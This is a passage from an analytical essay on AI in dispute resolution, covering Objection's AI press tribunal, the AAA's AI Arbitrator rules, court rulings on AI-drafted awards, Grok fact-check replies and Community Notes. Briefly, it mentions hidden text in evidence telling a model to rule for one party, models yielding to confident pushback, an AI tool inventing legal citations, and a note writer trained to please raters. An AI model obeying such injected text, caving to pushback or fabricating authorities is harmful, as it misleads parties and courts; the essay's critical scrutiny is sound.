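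Chris Vlasto, who used to run investigations at ABC News, said that lawyers and standards staff there vetted such reports and required corroboration. A tribunal could ask for evidence of that process without asking for names. Objection's procedure seems poorly suited to this, because the employee would have to give a voice deposition to a company that promises to publish the entire record, and his manager might recognise his voice.

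Objection has kept some of its own investigators anonymous. D'Souza said naming them during a case would let a rich and powerful person bribe them, and that the company would publish their names when the investigation ended. Reporters protect sources for much the same reason. Because of the delay, an author can't object to an investigator's conflict of interest until after the investigation. Gideon Benaim, who chairs the Society of Media Lawyers, told Smith that the investigators' identity and independence would be a central question.

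### The argument from the cost of litigation

D'Souza's best argument is that getting justice for Hogan took ten years and $10 million, which most people could never afford. Objection argues that an expensive legal system makes challenging the press a luxury, and that news is less trustworthy as a result. Both claims seem right to me. A care-home owner harmed by a false story may not have the savings to hire a libel lawyer. IPSO is free, but it can't help him if the publisher isn't a member. A competent investigation for $2,500 would be good value for him.

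Hogan's case is a poor illustration, however, because he sued for invasion of privacy over a real tape. As The Intercept points out, Gawker had the video to prove its story. A tribunal that judges only whether a statement is true would presumably have ruled for Gawker.

D'Souza also argues that AI judges are more consistent than tired, overworked human ones. He cites research by Posner and Saran, although they reject the idea that their model was the better judge. Ruane answered that people decide what an algorithm prioritizes, so it carries their biases. Viet Dinh, former chief legal officer of Fox Corp., was more favorable, telling SAN that "Objection gives the facts to belie the myths."

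In *Peter Thiel-Backed “Objection” Turns the Gawker Playbook Into an AI Tribunal*, Freund quotes a lawyer who called Objection "a high-tech protection racket for the rich and powerful". That is too strong, because nobody asks the reporter for money. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained more plausibly that the scheme would send mobs to harass journalists. She also said she would worry more about AI making the verdicts look objective if she thought anyone would take them seriously.

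D'Souza told Smith that Objection's rulings have "the same authority or force as a newspaper article". By that description, an uninvited verdict is one more publication that readers can weigh against the original story. Objection's default judgments and permanent score are hard to reconcile with that description.

The company's optional contract, a Truth Arbitration Agreement, fits his argument better. Objection says that its rulings may be enforceable under arbitration law if both sides have signed one in advance. The newspaper and the care-home owner would then have consented, and both would save the cost of a trial. Benaim asked why anyone would choose Objection over mechanisms that people already recognise as legitimate. A newspaper facing an expensive libel claim might choose it if the agreement gave the newspaper weeks to answer, specified who had the burden of proof and allowed someone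 to question the employee in confidence.

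## Arbitration: awards drafted or made by AI

A company that has agreed to binding arbitration can't ignore the award the way a newspaper can ignore an uninvited verdict from Objection. Courts will enforce the award much as they enforce a judgment, and the parties have given up most of their right to appeal in return for a quicker decision. If the arbitrator misreads an important document, the loser usually can't get the award overturned.

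Suppose, in another dispute, that the main contractor renovating the care home withholds $60,000 from the firm that installed the lift because the firm finished three weeks late. The lift firm blames the contractor for not having the shaft ready. Both have emails, delivery notes and site diaries, and neither wants to pay for a hearing.

### How a case moves through the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, called it the first time a major arbitral institution had used AI to generate awards. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the system was trained on more than 1,500 of the association's construction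 awards and on examples that experts had labelled. The association has since opened it to other commercial disputes with the same limits on parties and witnesses.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version of February 18, and its help pages describe the procedure:

1. The lift firm files its claim, agrees to the AI-led process and pays $2,500.
2. The contractor has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the lift firm gets its money back, and any existing agreement to use the association leads to an ordinary arbitration instead.
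3. The two sides take turns to submit arguments and documents, with ten business days for each turn. A counterclaim costs another $2,500.
4. The software summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The software lists the key issues for a human arbitrator to edit. It then analyses them, and she can comment on the analysis.
6. The software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it, and signs.

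Silence at the second step doesn't count as consent, unlike at Objection, where silence can lead to a default finding. But once the contractor has agreed, the case goes ahead even if the contractor submits nothing.

The parties' check in the fourth step protects well against invented or misread evidence. If the summary gives the wrong date for an email, the lift firm can say so. But the parties never see the analysis or the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, so the firm can't object if the analysis treats that email as unimportant. In the disability case, George Eldridge at least got a provisional decision with reasons. Showing the parties a draft here would invite the sort of pushback that sways language models, but the arbitrator could read their replies herself without passing them to the model.

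After the award, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections, but the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical or calculation errors, not her finding about who caused the delay.

### What the human arbitrator adds

Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision". The association says on its website that the AI doesn't decide cases. Both descriptions could be accurate if the arbitrator actually considers the case afresh. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* likewise argues that the safeguard as a whole works only if arbitrators examine the underlying case themselves.

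Editing the list of issues gives the arbitrator some control before the software analyses anything. She then reads its analysis and draft, and the rules don't require her to write down her own view before reading them.

She also needs time, and the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The $2,500 covers both her pay and the association's administration, in proportions the rules don't specify. For comparison, IAALS's *Expedited Fast Track Roadmap* gives $1,750 as the association's flat rate in 2024 for a human arbitrator in a fast-track construction case. If her share were $1,000 and she normally charged $400 an hour, it would pay for two and a half hours. That might be enough for a dispute with 40 pages of documents, but not for one with 400.

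The software also chooses the arbitrator from the association's national roster. This prevents a frequent customer from picking a favourite, but the rules don't state the selection criteria. If the software learned to select arbitrators who finish quickly, it could end up choosing those who change its drafts the least. A random draw among qualified arbitrators would avoid this.

Parties have more influence over removal. Under the rules, the association "will remove" an arbitrator if a party objects to her for bias, lack of diligence or another legal reason. The rules set no limit on the number of objections. Read literally, they would let a company with many cases remove arbitrators who had ruled against it. A former arbitrator alleged that card companies did something close to this at the National Arbitration Forum. The association's website lists 17 arbitrators on the panel. If the software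 chose evenly among them, a company with 50 cases would meet each one about three times.

### What the association has published about results

The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and delivers decisions 20% to 25% sooner. Its website attributes the time saving to "early results", but the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same percentages in October 2025, before the service opened. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. So the percentages began as estimates from testing, and nothing on the website shows that completed cases have confirmed them.

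They also don't match another projection. Akin Gump reports that the association expects a case that usually takes 60 to 75 days to take 30 to 45 with the AI Arbitrator, or 40% to 50% less time. The rules allow much longer. If both sides use all their time and there is no counterclaim, the four turns and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries.

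The website doesn't give the number of cases or awards, an error rate, or how often arbitrators change the drafts. Travers Smith, another law firm, suggests that parties would like to know whether human review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. The association could publish totals for this without revealing anything confidential, though even a high approval rate would be hard to interpret, for the reasons that apply to any human review.

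The cost saving may be smaller than it sounds. If the percentages refer to the fee, a $2,500 case would otherwise have cost about $3,850 to $4,550, a saving of $1,350 to $2,050. For a lift firm that is rightly owed $60,000, a drop of two to three and a half percentage points in its chance of winning would cancel that saving. The firm might also save on lawyers or win more often, but it can't tell whether it would benefit overall without knowing the error rate.

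### Awards made by the AI itself

The makers of Arbitrus.ai propose that the AI make the award itself, with no human arbitrator to revise it. Because they sell the product, a buyer should treat their test of it as evidence from an interested party until someone independent has repeated it on disputes the makers haven't seen. The buyer should also ask for separate error rates for claimants and respondents.

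Removing the human arbitrator is more honest about who decides than having a hurried arbitrator sign every draft. But the parties would lose the only reviewer with the power to correct a wrong finding of fact, since courts generally won't correct one.

An AI arbitrator's decision may also not legally count as an arbitral award. France's code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The US Federal Arbitration Act refers to "arbitrators" without defining them as people, so the makers of an AI arbitrator could argue that the parties may appoint software. An opponent could answer that Congress had only people in mind when it wrote the Act in 1925.

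If a court refused to treat the output as an award, the winner might still sue the loser for breaching their agreement to accept it. That would be slower and would defeat much of the purpose of arbitrating.

### When a court will set an award aside

The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award on a few grounds, all of which concern the conduct of the arbitrator or the parties. An ordinary mistake of fact or law isn't one of them. The table summarizes the grounds and gives examples of how each might arise when AI is involved.

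| Ground | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Corruption, fraud or undue means | The contractor hides text in a document that tells the model to rule for it |
| Evident partiality or corruption in the arbitrator | The arbitrator conceals that she does paid work for the contractor |
| Refusal to hear important evidence, or other misconduct that harms a party | The software drops an exhibit, and the arbitrator knows but refuses to look at it |
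| Exceeding the arbitrator's powers | The parties agreed to a human decision, and software made it |

In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that parties can't by contract add to the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for vacating or modifying an award. Parties that want protection against factual errors should therefore agree on an appeal to a second arbitrator.

The last ground was at issue in *LaPaglia v. Valve*. Michael LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, a video-game company, and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging among other things that the arbitrator had used generative AI to write it. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* quotes his argument that courts have set awards aside when an arbitrator outsourced the decision to another person, and should do the same when an arbitrator outsources it to an AI. The court dismissed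 the petition on jurisdictional grounds, so it didn't decide whether the allegation was true or whether it would have justified setting the award aside.

A Quebec court ruled on the question in April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. A care provider and the association representing it had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline in the contract. Every legal authority he cited in the award was fictitious, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor. Justice Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

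The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. An arbitrator may use AI as he would use a research assistant, but the reasoning must remain his. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that a false citation does not automatically undo an award. In this case, however, the invented citations were central to the reasoning, so the court inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority.

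The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, however, told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If his account is accurate, the court was wrong about who made the decision, and the AI supplied false support for a decision he had already made. The parties still had a serious grievance, because they couldn't assess his decision from authorities that didn't exist.

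English law might treat such a case differently. The losing party would have to show a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have decided otherwise without the irregularity. If the 90-day deadline would have defeated the claim anyway, Mayer Brown's analysis suggests that the award could survive. A party can also lose the right to complain about an opponent's invented citation if, with reasonable diligence, it could have discovered the problem during the arbitration. Checking a citation takes minutes, so lawyers in London should check the other side's citations as well as their own.

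Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, raises the harder problem of how to detect excessive reliance on AI when an award contains no glaring mistakes. If an arbitrator signs a competent AI draft unread, the award won't contain an invented source, such as a fictitious professor, that reveals the delegation. False citations will become a worse test of delegation as models improve, because they reveal careless use of AI but not use that an arbitrator has carefully concealed.

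To check what the arbitrator did with the draft award, the losing party would need the draft, the edits and the times. Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, it can pay for copies of documents the association holds, unless the association decides they are privileged or confidential. It is unclear from the rules whether this includes the draft award. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. The lift firm could therefore lose without finding out whether the arbitrator changed the draft at all.

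A party that had agreed to an AI draft followed by human review would also have a different legal argument from LaPaglia's. It couldn't object to AI writing the draft, but it could object that the human review never took place.

### Partiality and what the parties should be told

Arbitrators must disclose interests and relationships that could raise doubts about their impartiality. The association's rules apply this duty to the human arbitrator throughout the case, but they do not require anyone to tell the parties about the model's developer or its training.

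Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* raises the question of which past cases the American Arbitration Association (AAA) used to train its AI arbitrator, and who won them. Suppose that main contractors won 70% of the training cases because they kept better site diaries. A model might learn to give weight to good diaries, which would be fair, or to favour main contractors, which would not. The 70% figure alone couldn't show which it had learned. A test that swapped the parties' roles but kept the quality of their records the same would be much more informative. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* video series describes checks for reliability and bias, and publishing the results would help parties more than a general assurance.

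A losing firm that proved that the model was biased would still face a legal difficulty. Cases on evident partiality, such as *Commonwealth Coatings*, usually concern an arbitrator's dealings with a party, and a model can favour contractors in general without any such dealings. A court might still decide that "partiality" covers this bias, but that would extend the law, so a firm would do better to demand the test results before it consents.

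### Enforcement in other countries

Most countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce arbitral awards from other member states. The exceptions are again narrow. A court can refuse if the losing party had no proper notice or couldn't present its case, if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement, or if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy.

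Whether the exception for procedure applies to an award drafted by AI depends on what the parties agreed. An award that software drafted and an arbitrator revised follows the agreement if the two firms chose that method, but departs from it if their contract promised a human decision. A detailed clause on the use of AI therefore helps the winning party defend the award.

The losing side can still challenge an award when both sides have consented to the use of AI. Akin Gump points out that the Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators", and that a loser might argue that an AI-drafted award doesn't qualify or offends public policy. The first argument seems weak against an award that a person has revised and signed, and much stronger against one from Arbitrus.ai. Before agreeing to let AI draft or make an award, a firm should check whether the countries where the other side keeps its assets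 would enforce it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if a court uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply law to facts. It also covers systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which includes arbitration, but the Act's preamble limits this second group to proceedings with legal effects for the parties. A binding award would count, but one of Objection's uninvited verdicts probably wouldn't.

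High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and risk management, and organisations that use them must arrange human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs. A careful operator would do some of this anyway. The logs could help a losing party find out what the human reviewer did, if the party can get access to them.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Operators should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date. American operators may also need to comply, because the Act can apply when people use a system's output in the EU.

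### Two construction firms that choose the system

Suppose the lift firm and the contractor agree to use the AI Arbitrator after their dispute over the $60,000 has arisen. Their consent is about as good as consent gets in practice, because each knows what the dispute is about, can read the rules, and can choose ordinary arbitration or a court instead. If the award stays within the dispute they submitted, the loser has a good reason to accept it, even if it thinks the arbitrator misread the site diary.

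The rules let the parties agree at the start that the award will be non-binding, in which case neither side may use it as evidence in later proceedings. They can also pause the case for 30 days to negotiate.

But the firms may not be equally well informed. A national contractor might have used the system 40 times and know how it treats late-delivery claims, while this is the lift firm's first case. The Resolution Simulator could widen the gap. Quinn Emanuel says it applies the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, but to one party's submission alone. The contractor could run its documents through the simulator, rewrite its argument and try again, then propose the AI Arbitrator only if it liked the results. I would want to know about any such runs before agreeing. The association could require both sides to disclose them, or give both sides the same number of free runs.

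None of this invalidates the lift firm's consent, since people often make binding agreements with someone who knows more than they do. But published results for each type of party would give the smaller firm some of what the contractor has learned from its 40 cases.

### A consumer whose contract names the model

John Smith, the man with the smudged camera, is in a weaker position. Suppose the seller's standard terms now require every dispute to go to an AI arbitrator and specify the model version it must use. The association currently offers its AI Arbitrator for commercial and construction cases, so the seller in this example uses another provider with similar rules.

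US courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, even if the customer clicked "accept" without reading them. The Federal Arbitration Act lets the customer challenge a clause on grounds that would invalidate any contract, such as extreme unfairness in how the parties made it and in what it requires. A customer might persuade a court that the seller shouldn't be the only one to choose the arbitrator. Under EU law, which protects consumers further, an agreement made before a dispute arises can't bind them to an out-of-court process that takes away their right to sue.

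Even if the clause is legally binding, it gives only weak support to the third premise of the argument from consent, that John knew what he was agreeing to and could have refused. Printing the model's name in bold type wouldn't help much. The Kleros experiment showed that the choice of model version can decide who wins. The seller can run 500 old complaints through three models and name the one that suits it, while John has only one complaint and doesn't know how the named model tends to rule.

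Rules like the association's would protect him less than they protect the contractor. Under those rules, the party responding to a claim can refuse the process. A consumer who wants a refund is usually the one filing, and he has to agree to the process to file. If the seller's terms allow no other route, he can refuse only by giving up the claim. A $2,500 filing fee would also equal the price of the camera.

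John may struggle to hold anyone responsible for a mistake, because under the association's rules neither it nor the arbitrator is liable for errors. Judges have similar protection, for good reason, but the public appoints them, and he had no part in choosing this system. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports on a related complaint about the association's ordinary consumer work. The association asked a federal court in Arizona to dismiss a proposed class action accusing it of monopolising consumer arbitration, arguing that the consumers were trying to hold it liable for contracts it had never entered into. That defence may be legally sound, but it leaves the company that wrote the contract as the only one answerable for the choice of arbitrator.

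To give customers good reason to accept its AI arbitrator, a seller should ask for their consent again once a dispute arises, and offer a human arbitrator at no extra cost to those who refuse. Someone independent should choose the model and publish how often consumers win contested cases under each version. If the system is as fast and cheap as sellers hope, many customers will choose it anyway, because someone with a dispute over a camera would probably rather have an answer this month than a hearing next year.

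## Content moderation: AI verdicts and notes on posts

The lift firm and the contractor can each refuse an AI-led arbitration, but someone who posts on X can't refuse to be fact-checked. If the local newspaper posts its care-home story there, any reader can ask Grok for a verdict on it. Volunteers and AI systems can also propose a Community Note, which X displays under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

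### An instant verdict from Grok

Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true", and kept those made under original posts that were still online. This left 29,294 posts. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to answer. When the researchers checked months later, 84.4% of the posts had no Community Note of any kind and only 3.3% displayed one. Displayed notes had appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

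Of the 19,042 posts on which Grok gave a true-or-false answer, it rated 51.4% true. Across all the posts it answered, it gave a mixed verdict on a fifth and declined to judge 2%. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A newspaper that receives a vague answer can't tell what it has to rebut.

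Nobody asks the newspaper for its evidence before Grok answers, and the newspaper can't appeal to a person. It can argue with Grok in the thread, but language models often give way to confident pushback, whether or not it is right. The fair verdict on the second warning would usually be "insufficient evidence", because the engineer's job sheet isn't online.

Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies typically reach small audiences, sometimes hardly anyone beyond the person who asked, so a mistaken reply often does little damage. But a reply under a popular post can reach many more people, and it gets no more checking than any other reply.

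### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set out the formula that X's algorithm uses to predict each rating:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is how generous raters are overall, and $i_u$ is how much more or less generous this rater is. The term $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and $f_n$ is the note's slant. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, which is the support that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain.

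The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. A penalty discourages large values, and it is five times heavier on $i_n$ than on the viewpoint terms. The algorithm therefore attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can.
2. It selects notes whose helpfulness score passes a threshold, and X displays them.
3. It repeats the calculation as new ratings arrive, so a note can appear and later disappear.

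Suppose 100 people rate two notes on the newspaper's post, 90 with a viewpoint of −1 and 10 with a viewpoint of +1. For simplicity, this example omits the penalty, sets $\mu + i_u$ to 0.4 for everyone and uses a threshold of 0.4.

Note A accuses the paper of hating business owners. All 90 people on one side find it helpful, and all ten on the other side don't. Note B points out that the second warning rests on one unnamed employee's account. On each side, 90% find it helpful. For Note A, the predictions match the ratings if

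$$0.4 + i_n - f_n = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 + i_n + f_n = 0$$

which gives $i_n = 0.1$ and $f_n = -0.5$. For Note B, both sides of the room average 0.9, so $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$.

| | Helpful ratings | Slant $f_n$ | Helpfulness score $i_n$ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 100 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Note B | 90 of 100 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

A simple vote would have treated the two notes the same. The ranking rule gives the newspaper some protection against a hostile majority, which it lacks when one model answers alone.

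However, the rule measures agreement, and people who disagree about politics can still be wrong about the same thing. A correct note on a divisive subject may also never get enough agreement to be published. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that only 11.5% of 1.8 million notes reached agreement on publication. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post.

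Displaying a note can also weaken the agreement among raters that got it displayed. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared. Once a note was visible, raters whose views resembled the writer's became more supportive, and those with opposing views became more negative. Some of the lost notes may have been wrong, but others probably disappeared because people who disliked their message began rating them.

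Community Notes contributors can write a note confirming that a post is accurate, but X never displays such notes. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 of them on the posts they studied, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). If the newspaper's story is true, Community Notes therefore can't publicly confirm it, although a displayed note could still call it misleading. Grok can publicly confirm or reject the story.

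### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, and the same raters judge AI and human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5 mini to write. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
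|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful, so displayed | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |

Human writers had a head start, which may partly explain their apparent advantage in the first row. They could write a note at any time, while X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Later notes collect fewer ratings, and the penalty in the ranking formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

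Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Of the AI notes, 2.40% reached the display threshold, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence suggests that raters found the AI notes at least as good as the human notes, and perhaps slightly better.

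In their comments, raters more often credited AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased, which accounts for the advantage. They were about equally likely to call either kind incorrect. They also marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because the system had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

AI writers have since become a large part of Community Notes. X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those displayed, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's:

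$$\frac{52/41}{48/59} \approx 1.6$$

Part of this success comes from choosing posts that are likely to get a displayed note. The system also deletes its own notes when early ratings look poor.

Everyone who wrote the paper works on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company whose writer they are evaluating. Li and Bakker are more independent, but they thank three members of X's team and have written with them before. The ranking code and the ratings are public, so outsiders can check much of this work.

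Miller and colleagues stress that human raters still decide which notes X shows. This is a stronger safeguard than a single reviewer approving drafts. But the company trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful, and such training can make notes more appealing to raters without making them more accurate. For 42% of posts with a displayed note, only AI writers had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need for an alternative, but some may have arrived too late or not known enough to spot an error.

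The two systems on X also overlap. Grok models research or write many of the notes, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's study cited Grok. When Grok and a note agree, a reader may have only one source of evidence.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms. The European Commission enforces them against the biggest platforms, which at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and national authorities deal with the rest (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). X and Meta's main platforms are among those the Commission oversees.

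If a platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, because it thinks someone broke the law or its own rules, it must send that person a statement of reasons. The statement has to give the facts and the rule the platform relied on, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision.

The user can then complain to the platform free of charge. The platform can't decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. However, the Act sets no minimum time for staff to spend looking at the post.

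A Grok reply or a Community Note leaves the post in place, so these duties probably don't cover either. The newspaper would have a right to reasons if X hid its story, but not if Grok called the story false.

### The outside dispute bodies

A user can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The platform must engage with the process in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

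Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) contains the largest set of recent figures. The Centre, based in Dublin, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. When it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time, up from 59% in its previous report.

As with any appeal figures, 74% isn't the platforms' overall error rate. The rise also doesn't prove that moderation got worse, because a change in the mix of cases could explain much of it. The previous report covered only 45 reviewed cases about scams that platforms had left up. The new one covers more than 1,000, with rule violations in 86% of them, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).

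Most users never get a decision on the merits. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld the platform after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned the platform after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Ruled for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of the time when default decisions are counted. Ruling against the platform makes sense when only the platform has the deleted post, because otherwise it could win by withholding the post. But the user doesn't learn whether the post broke a rule, and the platform can ignore the result. In the later period, the centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two.

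The centre asks whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. It doesn't aim to decide whether a post was true, although a rule against misinformation can raise that question. It appears to have upheld all 12 of the misinformation removals it reviewed in the year to March 2026. Twelve cases are too few to show that platforms are reliable on disputed facts, because even if none was overturned, the error rate could be as high as about 22%.

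In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) report how often platforms comply, using figures from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. In its 2025 cases, the final treatment of the content matched its recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, so a user who wins against Meta may find that nothing changes.

### Who pays for the outside review

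All eleven certified bodies are free to users and charge the platform whether it wins or loses, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). In a laboratory experiment, outside review made the platform's own decisions more accurate, but complainants paid a fee that was refunded if they won, and decisions were binding. The real system has neither of these features, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it works. The Commission's first draft of the law was closer to the experiment.

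Sullivan and colleagues argue that free access for users rewards bodies for handling as many cases as possible. They work with an industry partnership whose members must pay the fees, but the incentive is real. Users choose the body, so any body that charges them is at a disadvantage. A body that often ruled for platforms might also struggle to attract users, even though it earns the same fee whichever side wins.

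A fee that depends on the result would be worse. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a body that opened in September, announced that platforms would pay for "decisions found against them". If that means they pay nothing when they win, the body earns money only by ruling for users, much like the mayor in *Tumey*, who was paid only for convictions. The wording may be imprecise, but the body should publish its full fee rules either way.

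### Meta's Oversight Board and automated removals

Meta created the Oversight Board to review its decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and funds it through a trust. Meta has committed to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but not its broader recommendations. The board takes few cases, so most users can't rely on it for a remedy. It has been more useful for finding faults that affect many posts.

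In one of its first decisions, in January 2021, the board considered an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer. An automated system had removed the post for nudity, although Meta's rules allowed nudity for health awareness. The board recommended that Meta tell users when automation had removed their post, let them appeal to a person in certain cases, and audit a representative sample of automated removals.

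A 2022 Oversight Board decision concerned a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. A Meta employee had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software then removed matching posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank, where it could trigger more removals, until the case reached the board.

Those appeals reversed about 210 removals but did not fix the mistake that caused them. An AI adjudicator can fail in the same way if it stores a wrong finding and applies it to every similar claim. When an appeal succeeds, the operator should search for other rulings based on the same finding and reopen them.

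### How much process a label deserves

The factors in *Mathews* suggest that labeling a post requires less process than removing it, and that removing a post requires less than closing an account. A label leaves the post available, so readers can judge both the post and the label, while a removal deprives the author of an audience for it. Losing an account can cut off income, contacts and years of photographs.

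| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Grok verdict | Cited evidence, and "insufficient evidence" when a search can't settle the claim | Human check if the author objects and many people have seen it |
| Community Note | Agreement among raters with different views | A visible reply from the author, and new ratings |
| Removal | A check on the rule and the context, with reasons sent at once | Prompt review by a person who can restore the post |
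| Account suspension | Warning and a chance to answer, unless delay would cause serious harm | Full review by a person who can see all the evidence |

A label can do harm, however. Miller and colleagues cite research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. Correcting a wrong label doesn't fully undo its effects, because some people have already seen it. If half of a post's remaining views occur every seven hours, about 9% of viewers will have seen the wrong label before a correction made after one hour, and 91% before a correction made after a day. Appeals Centre Europe's average of 65 days would be far too slow for a label on a news story, but still worth the wait for a user who would otherwise lose an account permanently.

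Account suspension is the most serious sanction, but in practice it gets some of the weakest review. By March 2026, the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but had been able to review the relevant content in fewer than 150.

### The argument from scale

Platforms make too many decisions to hold a full hearing for each, and a false post may spread widely during the wait. These are fair objections to full hearings, but they don't rule out a more limited form of review.

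Wack and Warren's original 10% sample contained 47,899 requests over 59 days, which implies about 8,100 a day. At 15 minutes each, human review would take roughly 2,000 hours a day, or about 250 full-time reviewers. That would be expensive but possible for a large company. The real total is higher, because the sample covers only a few English phrases. Reviewing every request would also be wasteful, since few people see most of the replies.

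Three cheaper methods cover different parts of the problem:

- Sampling tells the platform how often its verdicts are wrong and which kinds of claim cause trouble. It does nothing for a newspaper whose case isn't in the sample.
- Delayed review lets the platform act first and hear the author later. It suits scams and other urgent harms, but the hearing has to come while the result still matters.
- Fast correction limits the damage from a wrong label. Someone has to notice the mistake first, and people who have already seen the label won't necessarily see the correction.

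A platform could combine them by auditing a random sample of verdicts, sending a contested verdict to a person once a set number of people have seen it, and telling people when a verdict they saw has been withdrawn. The newspaper would then have a remedy if Grok's mistake spread, and the platform would not need to hold a human hearing for every question about a football score.

The argument from scale is much weaker for suspended accounts, because there are far fewer of them than posts and the owner has more to lose. Platforms sometimes tell Appeals Centre Europe that they can't locate the content that led to a suspension. They could save a copy with little effort when they suspend the account, and without it no outside reviewer can judge whether the suspension was right.
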